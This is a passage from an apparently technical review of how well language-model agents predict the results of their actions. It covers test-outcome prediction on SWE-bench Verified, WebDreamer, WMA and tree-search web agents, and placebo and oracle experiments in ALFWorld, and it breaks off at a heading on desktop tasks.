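A coding agent more often needs to know whether a test will pass than what a function will return. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) studied this with 435 examples from SWE-bench Verified. They started with tests that fail on the original code and pass after the correct fix, and recorded runs before and after the fix.

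Twelve models then predicted the outcome from the code alone. The prompt contained the test file and every function that the test would execute, which the researchers had identified by running it. This is more help than an agent normally gets, because an agent usually has to find the relevant code itself. Each model gave a short explanation and a verdict. It also estimated running time and peak memory, and listed the functions and lines that would use the most of each.

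The study scores the verdicts by recall, the share of failing tests that the model predicted would fail, and precision, the share of its "fail" predictions that were right. GPT-5.5 had a recall of 0.735 and a precision of 0.987. Out of 100 failing tests, it would catch about 74 and predict that the other 26 would pass, and it would wrongly predict that about one passing test would fail. Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 0.345 and a precision of 0.821, so it would catch about 35 failing tests, miss 65, and wrongly predict that seven or eight passing tests would fail.

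F1 combines the two measures, and a low value of either pulls it down:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 score, 0.842, followed by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at 0.604. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.486. F1 does not show whether a model misses failures or predicts ones that do not happen. GPT-5.4 scored 0.378 with a precision of 0.959. It was almost always right when it predicted a failure, but it predicted very few.

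The models' most common error was predicting that a failing test would pass. All twelve predicted too few failures. The published rates are consistent with exactly 200 failing tests, which would mean that GPT-5.5 predicted 149 failures, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted 84 and GPT-5.4 predicted 49. If the other 235 tests passed, always answering "pass" would have been right 54% of the time, compared with about 66% for Claude Opus 4.7.

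Bogomolov and Zharov attribute the bias to models judging code by its names and comments instead of by what it does. Models may also guess "pass" when unsure because tests in published projects normally pass. That is a poor guess when an agent has just edited the code, and nearly half the tests here failed.

The bias may not extend to every kind of failure. In GlobeBench, models did better on actions that returned an error than on those that succeeded, although the gap almost disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared items built in the same way. A command that needs a deleted file fails for a reason the model can read in the history, whereas a failing test often depends on a subtle bug that the model has to find.

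Estimates of time and memory were poor. The best model's running-time estimates were off by a factor of about four on average, and Claude Opus 4.7's by about fifteen. Most models guessed too high. The prompt did not describe the machine, so some of this error was unavoidable. The models also did poorly at listing the most resource-intensive functions, even though these depend mainly on the code. The function that used the most time or memory appeared among a model's first five guesses less than 20% of the time, and most of the listed functions never ran. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supervised some of the study's runs, kept predicting that each would take about 20 minutes, but some took seven minutes and others two hours.

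Meta's Code World Model did badly despite its training. Its F1 for predicting test failures was 0.316, and it predicted a running time of zero in 247 cases. The ability to follow a short function line by line evidently doesn't carry over to predicting how a whole library behaves.

Some models can recall SWE-bench Verified's fixes, so even GPT-5.5's score may be too generous as an estimate for unfamiliar projects.

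### Missing facts and wrong conclusions

A prediction can fail because the model lacks a fact, such as the contents of a file or the wording of a rule, or because it has every fact it needs and draws the wrong conclusion. Reading the file or rule supplies the missing fact but doesn't by itself correct bad reasoning.

WebShop is the clearest case of failure from missing facts. The predictor could not know which products the shop's search would return, and GPT-4o's success rate on replay was only 56% of its normal rate. When Li and colleagues began the episodes with real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%, so the predictor handled the rest of the shopping well enough. Missing facts probably also explain the low scores for web search in Qwen-AgentWorld.

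Records of past runs can also fill gaps in a model's knowledge of an environment. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) compiled such records into a reference work on each environment, which the predicting model could consult. Its predictions improved on all five dimensions of Qwen-AgentWorld's test. Such a reference work can show how a terminal's error messages are worded, but not which files exist in a new session.

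GlobeBench isolates faulty conclusions much better, because its builders checked that each answer follows from the visible history. The low scores there mean that models lost track of facts they had already read. This can easily happen when an action changes something without reporting it. Long and colleagues point out that deleting `report.txt` may print nothing, yet a later attempt to read the file must fail. The model has to infer the change when it happens and remember it, since no later output will mention it. The program tests also supply all the facts, and reasoning has a large effect on those scores, which suggests that many wrong conclusions come from too little reasoning.

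GPT-4 showed both kinds of failure in the text games. When it wrote out the whole state, it correctly predicted 38.6% of the environment's own changes with the full state and human-written rules in the prompt, and 24.4% without the rules. The rules helped, but most of the predictions were wrong even with them.

### An agent that can look

These evaluations force the model to predict, but an agent with a terminal can often run the test and read the result. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, which had a recall of 0.345, would miss about two in three failing tests only if it relied on its predictions instead of running the tests.

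In a Code World Model experiment with a smaller version of the model, adding records of Python execution to the training data raised CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the SWE-bench Verified score barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. This may be because an agent that can run code has less need to simulate it.

Other training has improved agents' performance. Zuo and colleagues trained a model only to predict single observations, with no tool calls. When it was then used as an agent, its score rose from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified and from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks. This training may have helped more because it used the outputs of real tools rather than the values of Python variables. No comparison model received the same amount of other training, so part of the gain could come from extra practice at reasoning over long histories.

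The team also checked the agent's unprompted predictions by searching its reasoning on Terminal-Bench for explicit statements about what would happen next and comparing each with the real observation. The share that were right rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it. In one task, both versions had to route messages through a mail server, which rejected the address as unknown. The untrained version reasoned that the server chooses a route before it checks the recipient, so it kept changing the routing settings and ran out of time. The trained version correctly reasoned that the server checks the recipient first, and it solved the task by adding the address to the list of known recipients.

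These figures are closer to $p$ for a working agent than any from a prepared test, because the agent chose the actions itself. They still leave out any assumption the agent did not write down. They also cover only cases where the real result arrived afterwards, so they don't show how often a wrong prediction did damage.

Models tend to predict more accurately on tasks they complete successfully. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) asked three models which lines of a program a test would execute, and their answers were more accurate for bugs they fixed than for bugs they did not. Differences in difficulty could explain this, since simple code is easier both to follow and to repair.

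Prediction is most useful when an agent can't see the result of an action before committing to it, as at WebShop's checkout, which ends the episode. Li and colleagues had agents consult the fine-tuned predictor before checkout and go ahead only if it predicted success. With up to two checks, all seven agents did better. GPT-4o rose from 29.4% to 32.4%, GPT-5 from 51.0% to 53.3%, and GPT-4-turbo from 17.7% to 33.3%. Most of the gains were small, and allowing more checks did not reliably increase them. With a limit of fifty, GPT-4-turbo's score fell back to 25.6%. The predictor prevented some bad purchases even though it got only about four in five next states exactly right.

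## Web agents that choose actions by simulated results

Gu and colleagues' web agent, WebDreamer, predicts the results of its candidate actions before every step, whereas Li and colleagues' shopping agents used a predictor only before checkout.

### How WebDreamer picks an action

In the main version, GPT-4o fills every role, with a separate prompt for each. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The model sees the task, a screenshot and a list of the page's elements, and proposes several candidate actions.
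2. A filtering prompt asks the model to drop candidates that are very unlikely to help. It can keep a single action if that one is clearly best.
3. For each remaining candidate, the model describes in a few sentences what would change on the page.
4. The model scores each predicted result as 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 otherwise. The agent averages several predictions and scores for each candidate.
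5. The agent executes the action with the highest average on the real site.
6. It observes the page that actually appears and starts again from there, until the model issues a stop action, the agent reaches its step limit or it keeps repeating one action.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a shopping site considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

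The scoring prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may not match the real site, and an instruction to treat unreasonable ones as probable failures. But the same model predicts the changes and scores them, so a false assumption behind a wrong prediction may also distort the score.

### How much the simulation helped

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which acts at each step without simulating outcomes. On VisualWebArena they also ran the tree search from *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), which tries candidate actions on the site itself. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Mind2Web-Live is another set of tasks, run on live websites that tree search cannot reset.

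| Agent | Source of the outcomes | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | none | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer | GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer | Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer | Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| WebDreamer | Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Tree search | the real site | 26.2 | – | – |

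With GPT-4o, WebDreamer got more than two thirds of the gain that tree search got from real pages. The samples are small, though. On Online-Mind2Web the gap is 11 tasks out of 100, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{100} + \frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{100}} \approx 0.065$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −2 to +24 percentage points. If simulation made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, would occur about 9% of the time. This calculation treats the two runs as separate samples, but both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise.

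Combining all three benchmarks gives stronger evidence. WebDreamer completed 118 of 437 tasks and the reactive agent completed 88, a gain of 7 percentage points with an interval from about 1 to 12. WebDreamer probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

The benefit also depended on the predictor. With Qwen2-VL-7B, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the reactive agent on two of the three benchmarks. Gu and colleagues then trained that model on 3.1 million interactions. A program clicked, hovered and typed at random on web pages, and a larger model described what changed between the screenshots taken before and after each action. The trained model, Dreamer-7B, came within two points of GPT-4o on every benchmark. Further training on 25,000 interactions from each VisualWebArena site raised its score there to 23.2%. Scores on the forum tasks did not improve, possibly because their pages are long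 and full of text.

An agent might also improve just by comparing several actions, without predicting their results. To test this, the team removed the prediction step and had the scorer rate the candidate actions directly. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, this reranking agent did slightly better than the reactive agent and clearly worse than WebDreamer. This is only weak evidence that simulation helps, because the published percentages correspond to 22 successes out of 114 tasks for the reactive agent and 30 for WebDreamer, a gap of eight tasks. Removing the predictions also shortens the text the scorer reads, a difference that placebo studies avoid by replacing the predictions with filler.

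Removing the filter also hurt performance. When the next step was obvious, simulating irrelevant alternatives added noise to the choice. The optimizer's curse would have this effect.

### Why longer horizons helped less

WebDreamer's standard horizon is one step. For longer horizons, the model also has to predict which action the agent would take on the predicted page and what would result. Gu and colleagues tried horizons of one, two and three steps on the 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. All three beat the reactive agent, but a horizon of one worked best.

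The main cause was that the model tended to imagine actions that would advance the task, even if the page it had just predicted did not offer them. For example, if the user wants the cheapest hard drive, the model might predict a page about the store's delivery terms and still imagine sorting the drives by price next. Such actions can make any bad first click seem to lead toward the goal, so all the simulated sequences start to look plausible and their scores no longer separate good first clicks from bad ones.

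The build-up of error that the simulation lemma describes is only part of the problem. The model also gives first steps credit for later actions that can't be executed on the predicted pages. Bad options gain more from this than good ones because the model has less to invent for the good ones.

### Searching on the real site

Koh and colleagues' tree-search agent looks further ahead, using real outcomes instead of predicted ones. At each step, it proposes up to five actions, executes them and has GPT-4o rate the resulting pages from screenshots. It continues from the most promising page, searching to a depth of five actions and expanding at most 20 pages, and then commits to the best path it has found. It backtracks by resetting the site.

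Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on all 910 VisualWebArena tasks and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 32.0% when it looked one step ahead, 35.0% at two steps and 37.0% at five. The success rate kept rising with depth, which suggests that WebDreamer's trouble with longer horizons came from its predictions rather than from lookahead itself.

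Even when an agent uses real outcomes instead of simulated ones, the model that scores them can make mistakes. When Koh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's ratings with the benchmark's own success check, the success rate on the same 200 tasks rose from 37.0% to 43.5%.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit the harm from irreversible actions by postponing them during its search. Before acting, the agent treats most button clicks and Enter presses as risky. Afterwards, it inspects the network requests the action caused. If they appear to have changed data on the server, the agent abandons all earlier pages and restarts its search from the current one. Only about 37% of the actions it had flagged as risky turned out to change anything permanently.

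WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, but little of that came from backtracking. On a subset of 155 tasks, the agent completed 54.8% by choosing among varied candidate actions without backtracking. Adding a plain tree search lowered this to 51.6%. Better handling of irreversible actions, a better selection rule and more careful backtracking together raised it to 60.0%.

### The WMA study

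In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first tested whether models can recognise the result of an action. They annotated correct action sequences for 100 WebArena tasks. For each task, the model saw one page and the correct action, and had to choose between the real next page and another page from the same sequence with very similar text. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and people did far better.

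The similar wording of the options makes this test hard. In one item, the action is a click on "Add to Wish List", and both options are pages titled "My Wish List". A model may know where the click leads and still pick the wrong version of the page. The score therefore shows that these models missed details, but it doesn't show that they had no idea what a click would do.

A second test measured how much knowing the outcome helps. The model had to pick the correct action from ten candidates, with or without seeing the page that each one led to. Seeing the true pages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 73%. These pages are equivalent to perfect one-step predictions, so the gain shows how much such predictions could help, though GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than a quarter of cases.

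The team then built a world-model-augmented (WMA) agent. It samples 20 actions from the main model and keeps the three most frequent. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 14,000 WebArena steps predicts the result of each action, another trained model scores the predictions, and the agent executes the action with the highest score. The Llama model describes only what changes on the page. Its training examples were made in two steps. An algorithm matched the elements of consecutive pages and listed which ones the action had added, removed or updated, and then a language model rewrote the list in plain sentences.

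On WebArena's 812 tasks, the full method raised success from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o as the main model, and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. Chance is unlikely to explain either gain. With GPT-4o-mini, success almost doubled on map tasks, from 11.6% to 22.3%, but barely rose on shopping tasks, from 18.8% to 19.3%. Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of search results made the shopping site hard to learn. Li and colleagues' predictor had the same difficulty in WebShop.

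These comparisons combine the effect of predicting with the effect of choosing among several actions. A smaller experiment on 200 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the main model, separates them:

- with no predicted state, so that the scorer saw only the current page and the action, the agent completed 36 tasks (18.0%);
- with predictions from GPT-4o-mini, given two examples but no training, it completed 35 (17.5%);
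- with the trained predictor, it completed 44 (22.0%);
- with a predictor trained to write out the whole next page, it completed 29 (14.5%).

Untrained predictions did not help here, and neither did Qwen2-VL-7B's on VisualWebArena. The agent solved only eight more tasks with the trained predictor than with no prediction, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +12 points, so this experiment does not establish that the predictions themselves helped. The poor result for whole pages is consistent with the team's explanation that most of a page stays the same after an action, so the repeated text obscures the few important changes.

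Errors built up when Chae and colleagues simulated several steps, so in an additional experiment they looked further ahead by executing actions on the real site. With three candidates per step, success rose from 17.1% at a depth of one to 19.6% at a depth of three. Simulating nine candidates at a depth of one did about as well, at 20.5%.

### What the predictor got wrong

Even after training, the WMA predictor left out much of what happened. Its descriptions covered 43% of the statements in the true description of the change, compared with 34% for GPT-4o. Chae and colleagues also manually sorted 50 wrong predictions from the WebArena runs.

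| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 42% | The prediction lists specific products, including a BMW hoodie, that the shop's page does not show. |
| Misunderstood page function | 26% | The agent types a new search without deleting the old text in the box, and the prediction shows the results it wanted. |
| Too vague | 24% | The prediction promises "a comprehensive layout of various order-related functionalities". |
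| Other | 8% | The prediction describes a page several steps further on. |

The sample contained only wrong predictions, so these shares do not show how often the predictor errs. They also do not show which errors changed the agent's choice, but the examples give some indication. The search box error is the clearest danger because the predictor forecasts success for an action that will fail. An invented product could make the wrong link look right. A vague statement is true, but if it fits every candidate, it does not help the scorer choose between them.

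The team also tried using predictions to revise a single action. GPT-4o-mini completed 13 of the 112 map tasks (11.6%) on its own, 15 (13.4%) when it revised each action after reading the predicted result, and 25 (22.3%) when it chose among simulated results. To revise, an agent has to think of a better action itself rather than just recognise the best of the alternatives it already has. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, also distinguishes world models that simulate candidates for the agent to choose among from those that screen or rewrite an action it has already proposed.

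### Training a predictor to tell actions apart

An accurate description of the next page is of little use for choosing an action if it fits the result of another action equally well. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) therefore trains a model to write descriptions that distinguish one action's result from another's. The researchers merged recorded WebArena runs that passed through the same page, which gave them 7,730 pages where different runs had taken different actions. The model reads one of these pages and an action, then describes the result it predicts. A judge model sees only that description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action. The first model is rewarded if the judge matches the description to the correct page.

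On pages held out from training, the judge succeeded 80.8% of the time with this model's descriptions and 74.5% with Dreamer-7B's. The same base model, trained on the same data to reproduce the full next page, scored 47.8%, no better than guessing. This is further evidence against predicting whole pages.

GPT-4o also scored at chance (49.4%), although its predictions had helped WebDreamer. The tasks differ, since WebDreamer worked from screenshots and this test uses a text outline of the page. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 62.9% without extra training, so GPT-4o's result may reflect how it words its descriptions as well as what it knows about websites.

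Some of Dreamer-7B's predictions were about the wrong action. In one example, the agent opens a menu to choose a forum for a new post. The correct prediction is that a list of forums appears, but Dreamer-7B predicted that the agent would click "Create submission" and publish the post. An agent relying on that prediction might avoid a harmless menu, or proceed as if it had published the post.

Predictions can also make a choice worse. In a test of ranking web actions, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B preferred the right action over a wrong one 77.6% of the time without predictions. Full-page predictions from the model WebWorld-8B lowered this to 75.6%, while the new model's short descriptions raised it to 80.1%. When the ranker had to place the right action above all four wrong ones, accuracy rose from 42.8% without predictions to 51.5% with the full-page predictions and 54.7% with the short descriptions.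 The figures without predictions come from another team's runs, so differences in set-up may account for some of these changes.

The researchers finally tested a complete GPT-4o agent on WebArena-Lite, a smaller set of WebArena tasks. It completed 23 of 165 tasks (13.9%) when it took one action at a time, 36 (21.8%) when it chose among five proposed actions, and 47 (28.5%) when it also saw their predicted results. Choosing among several actions accounts for 13 of the 24 extra successes and the predictions for 11. The gain from the predictions has a 95% interval from about −3 to +16 points, so it too needs a larger test.

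### Where web agents stand now

The success rates from 2024 are out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 score 98% on 52 tasks in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of the points they still lose come from misreading the current state of the page, and better predictions of what a click does would not correct those misreadings.

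WebDreamer completed 37% of its Online-Mind2Web sample. The best score on that benchmark listed by Steel.dev, a company that tracks published results, is 97%. Scores vary greatly with the harness and the judge. Steel.dev lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5% in one set-up, while Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) reports 65.8% for the same model in another, with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. Some live-site tests remain hard. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* describes ClawBench, which has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms. The best result Steel.dev listed for it was 33.3%, from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

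Training on real outcomes has become an alternative to predicting them at every step. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (2026) presents a family of open web agents from the research institute Ai2 that improved through reinforcement learning. According to Le Fil IA, the agents attempted tasks on live sites, and a judge model rated each complete attempt. The largest agent scored 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web, almost ten points above Claude Opus 4.6 under the same judge.

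Tests of WebDreamer's method on newer models have given mixed results. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it with Qwen3-VL-Plus in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*. It scored 22.7% on VisualWebArena, the same as a reactive agent using that model, and 14.7% on Online-Mind2Web, against the reactive agent's 12.7%. That is about six extra successes across 533 tasks. With GLM-4.5v, success on 56 classifieds tasks rose from 21.4% to 33.9%, or from 12 tasks to 19. Today's best agents do far better on these sites than either model did, and they leave little room for improvement on the easier benchmarks. Testing whether simulation still helps them would therefore require tasks they often fail, such as those in ClawBench.

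## Experiments that replace the prediction with the truth or with filler

WebDreamer and WMA tested whether the predictions helped by removing them. This also left the model that rates the candidate actions with less text to read and no description of each action. Any of these changes could explain a lower score.

Experimenters can separate the causes of failure by replacing the agent's predictions with other text. In a placebo condition, the agent reads filler or other text with no information about the outcome. If it does as well as it does with its own predictions, any benefit did not come from the predicted outcomes. In an oracle condition, the agent reads the true outcome. If the truth helps and the agent's own predictions don't, the problem lies in the predictions. If the truth doesn't help either, a better predictor would do little for that agent.

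### Changing only the note

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, ran both conditions in ALFWorld, a household text game. In their lookahead agent, modelled on WebDreamer, a scorer reads a short note beside each candidate action and rates the action from 1 to 9, and the agent takes the highest-rated action. Only the notes changed between conditions. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B (Llama-8B, Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B below), and each scored its own predictions.

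The test used 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each decision had four candidate actions: the best action, two other valid actions, and one that could not take effect then, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had left. A planning program that had every object's location computed the shortest way to finish the game after each candidate. A choice counted as correct if no other candidate left a shorter route, so random guessing would be right about 26% of the time.

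The first row of the table gives the percentage of correct choices without notes. The other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Note beside each candidate | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Filler as long as the prediction | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The action's purpose, with no outcome | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
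| Its prediction for another candidate | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| The true outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| The true outcome, newly visible objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| The true outcome of another candidate | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| The true outcome, success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

True notes improved the scorers' choices and misleading notes made them worse, so the scorers clearly used the notes. But the models' own predictions made no measurable difference.

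In a second version of the test, the scorer saw all four candidates side by side and named the best one. Gemma-31B chose correctly 63.6% of the time without notes, 69.2% with its own predictions, and 70.3% with filler of the same length. Without the filler condition, the gain from 63.6% to 69.2% could have been mistaken for a benefit of the predictions.

### Why the models' own predictions did not help

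In one decision, Llama-8B's task is to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The agent is at `garbagecan 1`, where it has just seen the CD. Without notes, the scorer gives 7.34 to taking the CD, which is the right move, and 6.82 to going to `garbagecan 1`, where the agent already is. The model predicts that if the agent goes to `garbagecan 1`, it will arrive and see the CD. With this prediction in the note, the score of the useless move rises to 7.47, and the agent chooses it. The game would have returned "Nothing happens", and with that outcome in the note, the score falls to 5.04.

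Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that could not take effect, including every move to the place where the agent already stood and 95% of attempts to move an object the agent was not holding. Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B did so for 25% and 27% of impossible actions, although Gemma-31B almost always made the garbage-can mistake. The effect on the agent's choice depended on whether the predictions got executability right. When Llama-8B correctly predicted whether each of the four candidates could be executed, its predictions improved accuracy by 10.7 points. With even one such error among the four, predictions lowered accuracy for every model.

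The larger models were much better at predicting whether an action was executable, but this information could help them little because they chose an impossible action in only 3.7% and 2.6% of decisions even without notes. Their predictions also identified impossible actions most often where the scorer had already ranked those actions last (in 84% and 80% of those decisions, against 62% of the others). When the same model predicts and scores, its predictions mostly repeat information already reflected in its scores.

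If so, information from outside the model should help. It helped the weakest model, Llama-8B, which gained 5.0 points when it was given Qwen-27B's predictions instead of its own. Its share of impossible choices fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. The same predictions had no effect on Gemma-31B, which was already as good as Qwen-27B at identifying possible choices. Llama-8B's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models by about 3 points. When Chen and Chen used the game itself to correct only the predicted success or failure, all three models improved, by 5.2, 2.1 and 2.3 points.

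A simpler repair, which made the model state whether an action's preconditions held before predicting the outcome, worked less well. The share of impossible actions that the model wrongly predicted would succeed fell from 86% to 32% for Llama-8B, from 25% to 11% for Qwen-27B and from 27% to 3% for Gemma-31B. But accuracy changed by only −0.4, +1.3 and −0.2 points, respectively. Llama-8B had started to predict failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked, and the larger models were already avoiding most impossible actions.

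The gain of 8 to 11 points from true outcomes overstates what a better predictor could achieve. The true outcome of opening a drawer includes what is inside, which nobody can know beforehand. In the 572 decisions where the best action was to visit or open an unseen place, true outcomes added 18 to 21 points. The condition that hides newly visible objects gives a fairer upper limit for a predictor that applies the game's rules perfectly. It added 7.2 points for Llama-8B and only about 2.5 for the larger models, though good guesses about where objects are could add more.

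### Whole episodes gave a different result

Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 new games from start to finish, with up to 40 steps each. At every step, the agent proposed up to four actions, and the scorer chose among them using one kind of note. One kind, the recalled observation, contains what the agent last saw in the place an action leads to, or records that the agent has not been there. It includes no prediction. The table gives the percentage of games won.

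| Method | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring, agent takes its first choice | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Scoring without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Notes on each action's purpose | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Recalled observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| The model's own predictions | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Own predictions after a precondition check | 89.6 | – |
| Predictions for another candidate | 76.1 | – |
| True outcomes | 88.8 | 77.6 |

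Qwen-27B won 12 more games with its own predictions than with scoring alone, and about as many as it won with true outcomes. Yet most of its predictions were wrong. When the agent followed a prediction that an unvisited place held the object it needed, the object was there only 32% of the time.

Much of the benefit came from reminding the agent where it had been. Recalled observations alone produced 8 of the 12 extra wins. Without notes, 39% of the agent's moves led back to a place it had already visited. This fell to 32% with its own predictions and 29% with recalled observations. In one game, the agent had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then searched the same shelves again and ran out of steps. With its own predictions, it tried an armchair, a sofa, a side table, one shelf and four cabinets before finding a watch in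 a drawer. It had predicted watches on the armchair, which had none, and on a dresser, which had one but which the agent never visited.

The single-decision test could hardly detect this benefit. At least half of its decisions came within the first three steps, when the agent had little to remember. The grading also gave no credit for a sensible search. The planning program has every object's location, so it rates a second visit to an empty shelf as no worse than a first visit to an empty cabinet, even though checking the cabinet rules out a place for an agent that is still searching.

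Chen and Chen conclude that self-simulation restates what the agent already knows, so the scorer doesn't have to search a long history. This needs some qualification, because the prompts contain only the first observation and the last ten steps. When the agent returned to the first shelf in the watch game, its earlier visit was no longer in the prompt. Recalled observations appear to restore such visits, so they can supply facts missing from the scorer's prompt. The model's own predictions cannot do this, since the model writes them from the same ten steps. These predictions may have helped partly because the model guessed reasonably where things are kept. The 32% success rate is low, but it is twice the rate at which first visits found the object without notes.

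The results for Gemma-31B are less favourable to lookahead. The model performed worse when scoring without notes than when taking its first choice, and using its own predictions recovered most, but not all, of that loss. All these figures come from one run per condition, and the difference between predictions and recalled observations for Qwen-27B is only four games.

### Better predictions, little more success

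If predictions mainly serve as reminders, making them more accurate should not help much. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, using ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In a preliminary test with Gemma-4-26B, the agent made worse choices with noisy predictions than with none, and better choices with true outcomes.

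The team then built WorldEvolver, a predictor that records the results of earlier actions and derives rules from its mistakes. With Gemma-4-26B, it raised the share of exactly correct predictions in ALFWorld from 3.6% to 52.9%. A ReAct agent had a success rate of 24.6% with the predictor and 23.9% without any predictions. Withholding low-confidence predictions raised the success rate to 26.1%.

The researchers repeated the comparison for all eight combinations of two agent designs, two models and both environments. WorldEvolver beat the agent without predictions in four combinations, or in six when it withheld doubtful predictions. An older method that retrieves similar past steps lowered success in all eight, and another that imagines up to five steps ahead lowered it in seven. The differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, but they give little reason to expect adding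 predictions to help by default.

Another test varied accuracy more directly. When the researchers cleared WorldEvolver's record at the start of each run, its exact accuracy in ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. Clearing the record before each task lowered the success rate by only about one point. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because agents had five attempts at each task and kept the record between attempts. But a wrong prediction often does no harm. Showing predictions to Gemma-4-26B changed its intended action in only 5% to 17% of steps. Even after a bad action, the agent sees the real result and can recover.

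WorldEvolver also had trouble with impossible actions. In one case, the agent tried to take a soap bottle from a garbage can. The record contained a similar action that had worked, so the model predicted that the agent would pick up the bottle, but the game returned "Nothing happens". The model could see from past examples what happens when such an action succeeds, but not when it would fail.

### Training on wrong outcomes

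Several teams have trained a model to predict observations and found that it became a better agent. Qwen-AgentWorld improved this way, but its developers did not compare it with a model given the same amount of other training. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using a placebo.

One experiment used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation in ALFWorld. One copy received a higher reward the closer its prediction came to the true observation. Another was rewarded for matching a real observation from a different step, so it learned wrong outcomes. A coin flip decided the third copy's reward, regardless of its prediction. All three then played as agents, with a list of valid actions in the prompt.

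| Training reward | Correct predictions | Games won per attempt | Games won at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Match the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Match an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on true outcomes added about 26 points to the success rate per attempt, compared with 23 for training on wrong outcomes and 19 for training on coin flips. Correct information about the environment therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain. Without the list of valid actions, the copy trained on true outcomes did worst, winning 9.0% of attempts while the other two each won more than 14%.

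The untrained model could improve in many ways unrelated to prediction. It failed to carry out any action in 63% of its steps, because it wrote the command incorrectly or a precondition did not hold, and it repeated itself in a quarter of its steps. All three trained copies failed in less than 20% of their steps and repeated themselves in less than 4%. They also compared alternative actions more often. In one game, the copy trained on wrong outcomes reasoned that the microwave would not heat an apple, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave anyway, which worked.

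Coin-flip rewards also helped on the websites of VisualWebArena. After this training, a small vision model solved 80 of 201 tasks at least once in 64 attempts, up from 70. Che and colleagues did not train a copy on true outcomes there, so it is unclear whether those would have helped more.

These findings are consistent with Chen and Chen's. Wrong outcomes during training did little damage because the agent still saw real observations when it played. In the single-decision test, the scorer was given the wrong outcome when the choice was made, and accuracy dropped. Che and colleagues also used a weak model, and a stronger one that already writes valid commands would gain less from practice alone.

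### Real future screenshots on desktop tasks

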